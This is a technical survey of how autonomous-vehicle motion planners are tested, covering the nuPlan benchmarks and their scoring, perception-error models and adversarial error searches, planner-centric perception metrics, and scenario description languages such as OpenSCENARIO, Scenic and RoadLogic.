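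DeFT needs a failure to start from, so researchers comparing planners on ordinary traffic need a different set-up. Many use nuPlan, a dataset with its own log-based simulator. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

In nuPlan, the planner receives labeled objects instead of sensor data. A program produced the labels after the drives, so it could use later frames as well as earlier ones and be more accurate than a real-time system. It also inferred each traffic light's color from how traffic moved. Karnchanachari and colleagues left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made the labels less reliable, so nuPlan can't test a planner in those conditions.

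nuPlan's open-loop test scores how closely the planner's trajectory matches the human driver's over the next 8 seconds. In the closed-loop tests, a controller and a simple model of the car's motion carry out the plan for 15 seconds. Other road users repeat their recorded movements in the "non-reactive" version. In the "reactive" version, other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

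The reactive vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, s* the safety margin, a the maximum acceleration, and δ a constant. The vehicle speeds up until it nears its target speed or the gap shrinks toward the safety margin. It stays in the center of its lane.

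The closed-loop score for a scenario is a weighted average of several scores $s_j$, multiplied by penalties $m_i$ for serious failures:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The average gives a weight of 5 to keeping enough time before a possible collision, 5 to progress along the route, 4 to obeying the speed limit, and 2 to comfort. The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction, and failing to make progress. A planner that scores 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else gets 15/16, or about 0.94, but it gets zero if it also causes a crash with another vehicle.

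### Good imitators can be bad drivers

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran several planners on a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios they called Val14, with scores out of 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
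| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded trajectory | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small neural network whose only inputs are the center line of its route and the ego vehicle's recent motion. Although it receives no information about other road users, it had the best open-loop score of any planner. In closed loop, it did much worse than IDM, which Dauner and colleagues also used as a planner.

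An example in the paper explains both results. IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so it lost points only in the open-loop test. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was controlling the car, its small errors became part of its next input, and it eventually veered off the road. An open-loop test doesn't reveal this problem because each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it.

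PDM-Closed extends IDM. It generates 15 possible trajectories with different speeds and positions in the lane, simulates each one for 4 seconds, and picks the best. Its method for choosing closely resembles nuPlan's scoring, which probably contributes to its high closed-loop score.

An open-loop score can have little to do with how a planner drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each trajectory. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by adding a neural network to PDM-Closed that adjusts only the later points. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

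Karnchanachari and colleagues found a similar reversal. On a scale from 0 to 1, their version of Urban Driver beat IDM 0.90 to 0.30 in open loop but lost 0.67 to 0.76 in reactive closed loop. They warn that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage when surrounding traffic uses a similar model. This can't be the whole explanation, because IDM also won the non-reactive test, 0.73 to 0.68.

The last row of the table points to a weakness in the closed-loop tests. The human driver's trajectory scores 94 when other vehicles repeat their recorded movements but only 80 when they follow IDM. Dauner and colleagues attribute some of the lost points to the controller, which can drift from the trajectory. Since both versions use the same controller, most of the difference probably comes from the traffic, because vehicles following IDM no longer move as they did when the human driver was responding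 to them.

### What later benchmarks changed

One response was to keep the open-loop format and change the scoring. *NAVSIM* (2024) carries out a single planned trajectory for a few seconds and checks for problems such as collisions and leaving the road, instead of measuring its distance from a human driver's path. The planner never receives the result as feedback, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop.

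The new score tracks closed-loop results much better than the older open-loop measures. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared several methods with nuPlan's closed-loop results for 83 planners. Distance from the human trajectory and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with those results, while a score like NAVSIM's, based on a single trajectory, accounted for about 70% of the variation. Much of the trouble with the older open-loop tests therefore came from rewarding similarity to a human driver. Cao and colleagues raised the 70% to 80% by also running the planner on scenes prepared in advance with the car in slightly different positions. They gave more weight to scenes close to where the planner's first trajectory had ended.

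*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for systems that plan directly from sensor data, though it covered only eight. NAVSIM's score gave nearly the same ranking as a closed-loop test. The main exception was SafeDrive, a cautious system that fell from third place to fifth because the closed-loop test penalized slow driving.

Other researchers questioned the scenarios. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Simulator errors caused 20 of the low scores, for example by starting the ego vehicle off the road or making an object suddenly appear in front of it. In another eight scenarios, IDM vehicles did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Of the remaining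 23 low scores, 13 were basic failures such as getting stuck at a stop line.

Hallgarten and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by adding obstacles, traffic and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios. Its 80 scenarios include construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and required lane changes. PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, scored 92 on Val14 and 42 on interPlan, where it was still the best of the existing planners they tested. A high score on Val14 mostly shows that a planner can follow a lane without hitting anything.

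The behavior of the other vehicles can also change the ranking. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a model trained on human driving. On a set of difficult scenarios, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner, by 75 to 69 with IDM traffic but lost by 67 to 76 with the new traffic. On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 2. The new traffic model and Diffusion-Planner both learned from recordings of human drivers, so the new traffic may favor learned planners, just as IDM traffic may favor IDM planners.

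*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested planners against eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive, cautious and replayed vehicles. One planner, trained by driving among copies of itself, caused almost no collisions with those copies. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM vehicles, and further training did not steadily reduce it. Testing the planner only in the traffic it trained with would not have revealed the problem.

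## Perception errors in planner tests

Most of the tests described so far give the planner a correct list of objects. On the road, the list comes from perception software that misses some objects, reports others that don't exist, and gets positions and speeds wrong. A planner that passes every test with perfect inputs could still crash when the software fails to detect a cyclist for two seconds.

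The most serious objection to testing the planner alone is that it can leave out perception errors. In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road in poor light. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Cherian et al., 2020) reports that the investigation found the car's decision-making could not cope with realistic perception errors. Researchers have responded by deliberately adding errors to the planner's inputs while still testing it separately.

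### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Piazzoni and colleagues sort perception errors into four kinds: a missed object, a false object, a wrong class (such as a cyclist labeled as a pedestrian), and a wrong value for a property such as position or speed. Any error can last one frame or many, and an object can also repeatedly disappear from the list of detected objects and reappear.

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 14 meters per second (about 50 km/h) toward a stationary car 60 meters ahead, and perception misses the car at first. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give a formula for the braking an object requires:

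$$a = \frac{(v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{obj}})^2}{2\,[R - (v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{obj}})\,t_r]}$$

Here R is the distance to the object, the two v's are the speeds, and t_r is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds.

| Perception misses the car for | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 1 second | 46 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 32 m | 3.5 m/s² |
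| 3 seconds | 18 m | 7.1 m/s² |

If the ego vehicle can brake at up to 6 m/s², failing to detect a stationary car in its path for two seconds leads to firm braking, and failing for three seconds leads to a collision. If the stationary car is in a parking space beside the road, failing to detect it does no harm, no matter how long the failure lasts.

The same formula works for other errors. If the stationary car is 30 meters away but perception reports that it is moving at 10 m/s, the planner will calculate that it needs to brake at 0.3 m/s² when it needs 3.8 m/s². A false object 18 meters ahead triggers the same emergency stop as a real one. The stop is unpleasant on an empty road, but it may cause a crash if a truck is close behind.

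Most real errors seem to be mild. Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to the output of real perception software on two public datasets, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. In one case, the software missed a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles came to a stop. In another, a false object persisted for 19 seconds. The braking needed never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but it added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed for a car traveling at about 8 m/s.

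The effect of flicker depends heavily on the scenario. Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator and bypassed its perception software. Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while they randomly dropped that vehicle from the list of detected objects. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, and further increases made no difference. The longest gap between detections mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, Apollo could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

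Brief perception failures were more dangerous with a jaywalking pedestrian, because a pedestrian at the roadside becomes an obstacle only by moving, while a vehicle straight ahead is an obstacle at any speed. In this test, which replicated the failures behind the 2018 crash, Apollo received the pedestrian's position in every frame, but sometimes as a new object without the history needed to estimate speed. As the probability of this error approached 0.5, Apollo could not predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

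In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of perception error at a simulated intersection where the ego vehicle had to cross a stream of five cars. They ran 18,356 simulations, about half of them with errors. Missed cars, falsely detected cars, blind regions, delayed information and rotated positions all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Scaling the other cars' distances up or down reduced the safety margin without significantly increasing collisions. The researchers set the size of the errors by hand, and the scaling error could be as large as 100%, so these results can't show how often a real perception system would cause a crash.

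### How to build a perception error model

To estimate that, a tester needs errors that resemble those of the real software. A perception error model produces them without simulating any cameras or lidar. It takes the true surroundings W and returns them with an error added:

$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx W + \varepsilon$$

Developers build and use one as follows:

1. **Collect real output.** They run the perception software on recorded sensor data that already has human labels. These should not be the recordings that trained the software, because it will probably make fewer mistakes on familiar scenes. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, split the nuScenes training data in half, and used one half to train the perception system and the other to train the error model.
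2. **Compare it with the truth.** A program matches reported objects to labeled ones, as in an ordinary perception test. Unmatched labels are misses, unmatched reports are false objects, and each matched pair gives an error in position, size and heading.
3. **Fit the model.** The simplest version gives every object the same chance of a miss and adds random noise to its position. Better versions let the errors depend on the object's distance and class, on which sensors cover the area, on whether something blocks the view, and on what happened in earlier frames.
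4. **Inject the errors.** At each step of a simulation, the model alters the simulator's true list of objects and passes the result to the planner.

It is easy to leave out the dependence on time, and doing so can make a test far too easy. Piazzoni and colleagues modeled it with a two-state Markov chain, in which perception either detects an object or misses it, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. Let α be the chance that perception loses a detected object in the next frame, and β the chance that it recovers a missed one. In the long run,

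$$\text{share of frames missed} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{average gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ \text{frames}$$

Suppose perception runs at ten frames per second and misses an object in 20% of frames, so its recall for that object is 80%. The average length of a gap, or run of missed frames, depends on α, the probability that a detected object is missed in the next frame, and β, the probability that a missed object is detected in the next frame. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, each miss is independent of the last, and the average gap is an eighth of a second. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.04, recall is still 80%, but the average gap is 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 35 meters.

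Some models also can't produce every kind of error. Nascimento and colleagues point out that a model that only alters objects already in the scene will not create false objects. Testers also have to compare the plans, because a good statistical fit is not enough. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), error models that seemed to fit the data about equally well led the same planner to perform differently.

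### How close the plans come to real ones

Wong and colleagues made that comparison with recorded traffic from North American cities. They ran a real perception and prediction system on the lidar data and gave its output to two planners: PLT, a learned planner, and ACC, which follows the car ahead. They then ran the planners on the same scenes with either perfect inputs or inputs containing simulated errors. The table shows how far the resulting plans were, at 3 seconds ahead, from those made with real perception. It also shows how many of the collisions that occurred with real perception also occurred in the simulated version.

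| Inputs | PLT: distance | ACC: distance | PLT: collisions found | ACC: collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.5 cm | 25.2 cm | 58.2% | 32.4% |
| Simple random noise | 15.9 cm | 79.9 cm | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| Errors learned object by object | 7.0 cm | 20.0 cm | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| Errors learned from the whole scene | 5.6 cm | 17.6 cm | 74.3% | 74.1% |

The best model was a neural network that received the road layout, the areas hidden from view, and every object's past and future positions. Compared with perfect inputs, it brought the plans 41% closer to the real ones for PLT and 30% closer for ACC. The distances are averages over many scenes and only a few centimeters for PLT, so the collision figures matter more for safety. Tests with perfect inputs missed about 42% of PLT's collisions, and tests with the best model still missed about 26%.

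The 32.4% for ACC is doubtful. Wong and colleagues also report the overlap between real and simulated collisions, which falls with both false alarms and misses. This overlap cannot exceed the share of collisions found, yet they report 52.9% for ACC with perfect inputs.

Simple random noise found nearly all the real collisions, but only because it caused so many collisions overall. With PLT, the overlap figures imply that it produced about 1.7 false collisions for every real one, compared with about 0.14 for the best model. The plans made with random noise were also further from the real ones than plans made with no noise, so using a crude error model can be worse than using no error model.

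A model fitted to one dataset may also be wrong for another. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared two detection modes for PDM-Closed and IDM, the rule-based planners from the nuPlan tests. An error profile fitted to 46,469 objects from an older dataset, KITTI, predicted that the modes would differ in recall by 0.34, but the measured difference was 0.12, so the profile exaggerated how often the choice of mode would matter to the planners. With real detections, the choice affected how far PDM-Closed strayed from the recorded trajectory in only 104 of 1,440 traffic situations, and how far IDM strayed in only 30.

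### Errors that score well and still cause crashes

Random sampling may never produce the combination of errors that makes a planner fail. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such combinations. They looked for perception output that scored as high as possible on standard measures but still made the planner break a driving rule, in this case by causing a collision. One of their measures was the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with the accuracy of the matched boxes and has a maximum of 1.

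The search starts by removing one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole drive. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the time the vehicle is missing until it is barely long enough to cause one. It then restores some of the missing detections at random and adds small errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the perception score goes up and the collision still happens.

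Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five scenarios. They first tuned the system until it got through 100 random samples from an error model in each scenario without a collision. Their search for harmful perception errors still found collisions in all five. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimeters were enough to cause a collision. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) for that drive was 0.98. Most of the harmful sequences scored above the 99th percentile for a real detector on nuScenes. Following a car in the same lane was harder to disrupt. The highest NDS among the harmful sequences in that scenario was 0.81, with 148 of 475 detections missing.

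The perception errors were harmful because they clustered at moments when the ego vehicle was close to the other vehicle. Some of them also shifted the other vehicle's reported position step by step, which caused the software that tracks objects between frames to track it incorrectly.

It is unclear how often perception errors would cause these collisions on a real road. The harmful sequences were fairly likely under the error model, but small random changes to them usually removed the collision, so each one depends on a narrow combination of errors. There could be a great many such combinations, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate their total probability. None of the 100 sampled runs ended in a collision, but a planner that crashed in 2% of such runs would still have a 13% chance of getting that result. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so they could not brake to avoid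 a crash.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) used a more realistic error model for a similar search. The model can create false objects and errors that affect several objects at once, such as wrong headings for a group of parked cars. The search could move each of the model's internal variables, which control the pattern of errors, up to three standard deviations from its typical value. For one camera-based detector, the search raised the share of scenes in which the planned trajectory hit something from 3.36% with typical errors to 6.20%. For two other detectors, the share rose by 65% and 75%. The errors that caused these collisions were generally no larger than the detector's real ones.

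The tests were open-loop and covered only the next 3 seconds. They used a simple learned planner whose plans led to collisions in more than 3% of scenes even with the real detectors' output. A better planner might be less fragile.

### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

If a detection score of 0.98 is compatible with a crash, developers need another way to compare perception systems. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner twice, once with the labeled objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much its output changes. Their planner is a neural network that gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

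$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t}\sum_{x} p(x_t \mid \text{true})\,\log\frac{p(x_t \mid \text{true})}{p(x_t \mid \text{detected})}$$

Perfect detection gives a PKL of zero. As a simplified example, suppose there is one time step and the car can end up in one of two places, depending on whether it keeps driving or stops. With the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on. If a false object in the lane reduces this to 0.1, the PKL is about 1.76. If a false object in a nearby parking lot reduces it to 0.88, the PKL is about 0.002. Average precision would penalize the two errors equally.

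Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of scenes that PKL and NDS ranked differently and asked which scene's errors were more dangerous. People's answers matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. However, the researchers recruited the participants online, and some participants' comments suggested that they had not understood the task.

A large change of plan is not always a dangerous one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, point out that a false traffic cone may cause a wide but safe detour, while a small shift in the plan may be enough to hit a real cone. Their score, TIP, uses the planner's own valuation of each possible action. If a* is the best action given the true situation p, and q is the situation according to perception, then

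$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \Big\{\big[E_q U(a^*) - E_q U(a)\big] - \big[E_p U(a^*) - E_p U(a)\big]\Big\}$$

where E U(a) is the expected value of action a. In one of their examples, a car can drive on, which costs 10 if it hits a cone and nothing otherwise, or brake hard, which always costs 5. The cone is really off to the left, so driving on is better by 5. Perception places it 2 meters too far to the right, in the car's path, so braking seems better by 5. TIP is therefore −10. If perception had placed the cone 2 meters too far to the left, neither value would have changed and TIP would have been zero.

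TIP can also give surprising rankings. Li and Yang considered a car that is traveling at 14 m/s and fails to detect a stationary obstacle 20, 25 or 30 meters ahead. For a planner that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², TIP ranks the failure at 30 meters as the worst, because correct perception would have prevented only that collision. PKL ranks the failure at 20 meters as the worst. PKL's ranking has some merit here, because braking for the obstacle at 20 meters would still have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

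When ten drivers judged pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed, they agreed with TIP rather than NDS in 82% of cases, and with TIP rather than PKL in 61%. The choice of score can also affect development. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, its NDS tended to keep rising, but its TIP and PKL improved little after the seventh.

Both scores depend on the planner, and Li and Yang warn against comparing results from different planners. A faulty planner can also hide a perception error. For example, perception software that never detected vehicles behind the car would get a perfect score with the Autoware planner that ignored them. Some newer measures don't need a planner. The formulas from Kaul and colleagues use only distances and speeds, but they ignore lanes and traffic rules. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misdetections from unsafe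 ones and bases its score on the clearance a car needs to avoid a collision.

### Combining the tests

A tester can start by running each scenario with perfect inputs. If the planner fails, the fault is in its decisions. Piazzoni and colleagues found such a fault in Apollo when they put a pedestrian in the middle of the road. Apollo failed the test whether the error in the pedestrian's position was large, small or zero.

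If the planner passes a scenario, the tester can repeat it with modeled perception errors. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs every generated scenario twice, once with distorted inputs and once without. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the distortion must have caused any new failure. Testers can use random errors to estimate how often the planner fails, and adversarial methods to search for the worst cases.

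A failure in the second run may not be the planner's fault. In the braking example, no planner could have stopped for a car that first appeared on the list 18 meters away, so the remedy is better perception or a lower speed. But a planner needs fixing if it accelerates because a pedestrian has been missing from the list for half a second.

System tests have to cover what the error model leaves out. A model fitted to recordings from clear days contains no information about heavy snow. The models described here alter only the list of road users, so they don't test the response to a misread traffic light or an error in the ego vehicle's own position. Each new version of the perception software makes different mistakes, so developers have to collect its output and refit the model. They can get that output from recordings of system tests, and use the same recordings to repeat Wong and colleagues'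 comparison and check that the modeled errors still lead to realistic plans.

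## Scenarios and the formal languages that describe them

Every planner test needs traffic, which somebody has to specify unless it comes from a recording. A simulator needs more detail than the sentence "a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle", which leaves out the speeds, the gap, and what the other car should do if the ego vehicle brakes first.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the vocabulary standard ISO 34501, defines a scene as a snapshot of everything of interest: the ego vehicle, the other road users, the surroundings, and the relationships between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. In ISO's example, a pedestrian stepping into the street triggers the start of the scenario. The ego vehicle should slow to a stop, and the pedestrian's arrival on the far side can trigger whatever comes next.

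Testers describe scenarios at four levels of detail, which grew out of PEGASUS, a publicly funded German research project. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defined three of the levels: functional, logical and concrete. It separated them because safety experts looking for hazards early in development need plain language, while a simulator needs a number for every parameter.

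The fourth level, the abstract scenario, states formal constraints without giving step-by-step instructions. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, date its first definition to 2021. The ISO standard now includes all four, according to iTeh's *Road vehicles*, a summary of it. A cut-in on a highway looks like this at each level:

| Level | The cut-in |
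|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle is in the left lane of a highway. A slower car in the right lane cuts in just ahead of it. |
| Abstract | At the start, the car is one lane to the right of the ego vehicle and ahead of it. At the end, it is in the ego vehicle's lane, still ahead and slower. |
| Logical | The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s. The car drives at 10 to 18 m/s and starts to move over when it is 10 to 30 m ahead. |
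| Concrete | The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s. The car drives at 15 m/s and starts to move over when it is 15 m ahead. |

Only a concrete scenario can be run, and the one in the table still needs more detail, such as the lane width and how long the lane change takes. Menzel and colleagues point out that a single word like "truck" may have to be translated into values for size, weight and engine power.

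The logical scenario covers tests of very different difficulty. In the concrete version, the ego vehicle would reach the other car in 3 seconds if neither changed speed. Kaul and colleagues' braking formula, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, gives a required deceleration of 0.9 m/s². Other values in the ranges require anything from less than 0.1 m/s² to an emergency stop at 7.1 m/s². A tester who tried only the middle of both ranges (a gap of 20 m and a speed of 14 m/s) would see the planner brake gently, but would not learn how it handles the combinations that require an emergency stop.

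### Scripts and constraints

Two engineers who read the functional version would probably build different tests. A formal language removes most of that ambiguity and lets different simulators run the same file. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) complain that many testing methods use their own format, which ties their scenarios to one simulator. They say this happens because the standard languages are complicated, so researchers often avoid them.

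The best-known standards come from ASAM, an industry standards association. The older one, OpenSCENARIO XML, is for writing scripts. A file refers to a road map, lists the vehicles and pedestrians, and sets out a storyboard of actions with the conditions that start them. Without its XML tags, the storyboard for the cut-in might look like this:

```
at the start:          ego vehicle in left lane at 20 m/s
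                       car in right lane, 40 m ahead, at 15 m/s
when the gap is 15 m:  car moves one lane left, taking 2 s
after 20 s:            stop
```

If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap closes by 5 meters every second and the lane change starts after 5 seconds. Since version 1.1, a file can also contain ranges instead of single values. But Neurohr and colleagues note that the standard can't relate one parameter range to another, for example by requiring the car to be slower than the ego vehicle. Menzel and colleagues' definition of a logical scenario allows such relations, but nobody had used them in practice.

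OpenSCENARIO DSL, which followed in 2022, has little in common with the XML version except the name. In this language, the tester states what has to be true at certain points and leaves it to software to find movements that fit. A simplified version of the cut-in could be:

```
do parallel():
    ego.drive()
    other.drive() with:
        lane(right_of: ego, at: start)
        position([35..45]m, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
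        lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
        position([10..30]m, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
        speed([2..10]mps, slower_than: ego, at: end)
```

These lines don't specify when the car changes lanes, what path it takes, or whether it speeds up first. Any movement that meets the constraints counts as a cut-in.

Neurohr and colleagues compared constraints with parameter ranges mathematically. In theory, constraints can describe sets of scenarios that parameter ranges can't, but the proof depends on a car making infinitely many choices in continuous time, and they doubt that the difference matters in practice. Constraints help more by saving the tester effort. If a car can either hold its speed or slow down in each of ten seconds, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories. A constraint language allows all of them unless the tester rules some out, whereas a script with parameters needs a value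 for each of the ten choices.

Constraints are harder to turn into tests than parameter ranges. Software can draw thousands of sets of values from parameter ranges in seconds, but finding movements that satisfy a set of constraints means solving a logic problem, and for some very expressive languages no algorithm can always do it. Constraints do make it easier to check afterward whether a recorded drive contained a cut-in.

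### The cut-in as a Scenic program

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so a program defines a probability distribution over scenarios and each run samples one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe its syntax and sampling methods in *Scenic*, and have used it with several simulators and with Apollo on a test track. In the following program, `PlannerUnderTest` and `ChangeLaneTo` are placeholders for code that the tester would supply.

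```
model scenic.domains.driving.model       # roads, cars, basic behaviors

carSpeed = Range(10, 18)                 # m/s
gap = Range(10, 30)                      # meters between bumpers

behavior CutIn(speed, gap):
    # stay in lane until close enough (distances are between centers,
    # so add 5 m for the length of a car)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(speed) until (distance from self to ego) < gap + 5
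    do ChangeLaneTo(ego.lane, speed)     # move into the ego vehicle's lane
    do FollowLaneBehavior(speed)

ego = Car with speed 20, with behavior PlannerUnderTest(20)

# 3.5 m to the right of the ego vehicle and 40 to 48 m ahead
other = Car offset by (3.5, Range(40, 48)),
    with speed carSpeed, with behavior CutIn(carSpeed, gap)

require other.laneGroup is ego.laneGroup   # same direction of travel
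require other.lane is not ego.lane         # different lanes at the start
require eventually other.lane is ego.lane  # the cut-in has to happen
```

Scenic first samples a starting scene. The program doesn't specify the ego vehicle's position, so Scenic places it at a random point on the road network, facing the direction of traffic. Scenic then samples the other car's speed, the gap and the starting distance. It samples each named value only once, so the other car's initial speed is the same as the speed it tries to hold.

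Next, Scenic checks the scene against the first two `require` lines and some built-in rules. Objects must be on the road, must not overlap, and must be visible from the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle is placed on a road with one lane, the point 3.5 meters to its right may be on the sidewalk, in which case Scenic discards the whole scene and draws another. This is called rejection sampling. If a share p of the draws is acceptable, a usable scene takes 1/p draws on average, or about 200 if one draw in 200 works.

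Fremont and colleagues report that the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Scenic also reduces the number of attempts by ruling out some positions in advance. For example, if a car has to reach an intersection within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 m/s, Scenic samples only starting points within 150 meters of it. This pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. But if the requirements are impossible to meet, the sampling never ends.

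After Scenic accepts a scene, the simulation starts. At every time step, each car's behavior determines its actions, the simulator moves everything, and Scenic reads back the new positions. The `require eventually` line can fail only at the end of a run, so rejecting a run for this reason wastes a whole simulation.

Rejections also change the distribution the tester specified. Suppose each run lasts 10 seconds, the ego vehicle stays at 20 m/s, and the other car starts 40 meters ahead and changes lanes when the gap shrinks to 15 meters. At 15 m/s, the other car starts its lane change after 5 seconds. At 18 m/s, it would need 12.5 seconds, so Scenic rejects the run. The accepted runs therefore contain a higher proportion of slow cars than `Range(10, 18)` would produce, and a collision rate calculated from them applies only to that mix.

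Researchers disagree about how to classify Scenic. Neurohr and colleagues list it among the languages for abstract scenarios, while the developers of RoadLogic, a tool for OpenSCENARIO DSL, call it operational because the user must specify how a scenario unfolds. The cut-in program fits both views because it uses constraints for the starting scene and a script for the lane change.

### How RoadLogic makes constraints runnable

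A simulator can't run a list of constraints directly. Commercial tools can turn OpenSCENARIO DSL files into simulations, but Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, describe what they believe is the first open-source tool to do so. Applied to the cut-in, it would work roughly as follows:

1. **Build a state machine.** RoadLogic translates the file into a chain of maneuvers linked by conditions. The first condition is that the car is ahead and one lane to the right, and the last is that it is in the ego vehicle's lane, 10 to 30 meters ahead.
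2. **Find a rough plan.** It divides the road into cells one lane wide and one meter long, and divides time into steps of, for example, one second. A solver for answer set programming, a method for finding combinations that satisfy logical rules, then picks a change of speed and a lane for every vehicle at every step. The rules forbid collisions, stopping, and lane changes in consecutive steps. If the solver finds no plan, it adds another time step and tries again.
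3. **Turn the plan into driving.** The plan gives each vehicle a series of waypoints. A motion planner called FrenetiX drives the vehicles from one waypoint to the next in a simulator, following realistic vehicle dynamics.
4. **Check the result.** A monitor compares the recorded drive with the state machine from the first step. If they don't match, RoadLogic discards the run and makes a new plan.

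For example, suppose the solver places the ego vehicle in cell 0, moving 20 cells per step, and the car in cell 40, moving 15. After five steps they are in cells 100 and 115. If the car then changes lanes, they are in cells 120 and 130 one step later, and the last condition holds. An actual RoadLogic plan would need extra time at the beginning, because its vehicles start from a standstill.

Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven specifications, including following a car, changing lanes, avoiding an obstacle and several kinds of overtaking. They generated ten simulations from each, and all 70 met their specifications. Most specifications took minutes, and simulation usually took most of that time. In one version of overtaking, which required two lane changes, the solver took the most time.

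The ten simulations from each specification were very similar, because the solver tends to produce a new plan by changing only the end of the previous one. To get more variety, the researchers drew random values for parameters such as starting distances and generated 50 simulations per specification. The results varied much more, but some runs broke their specification and others timed out, especially in the overtaking scenario with two lane changes. The measure of variety compared only which cells the vehicles had occupied at any time, so it could not distinguish a gentle stop from a violent one in the same place.

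One generated scenario met every constraint in the specification for an overtake but wasn't really an overtake. The specification required one vehicle to start behind another in the same lane, move to the left of it, and end up ahead of it in the same lane. In the simulation, the first vehicle moved left and pulled ahead, and then the second vehicle moved left behind it. The researchers fixed the specification by requiring the second vehicle to stay in its lane.

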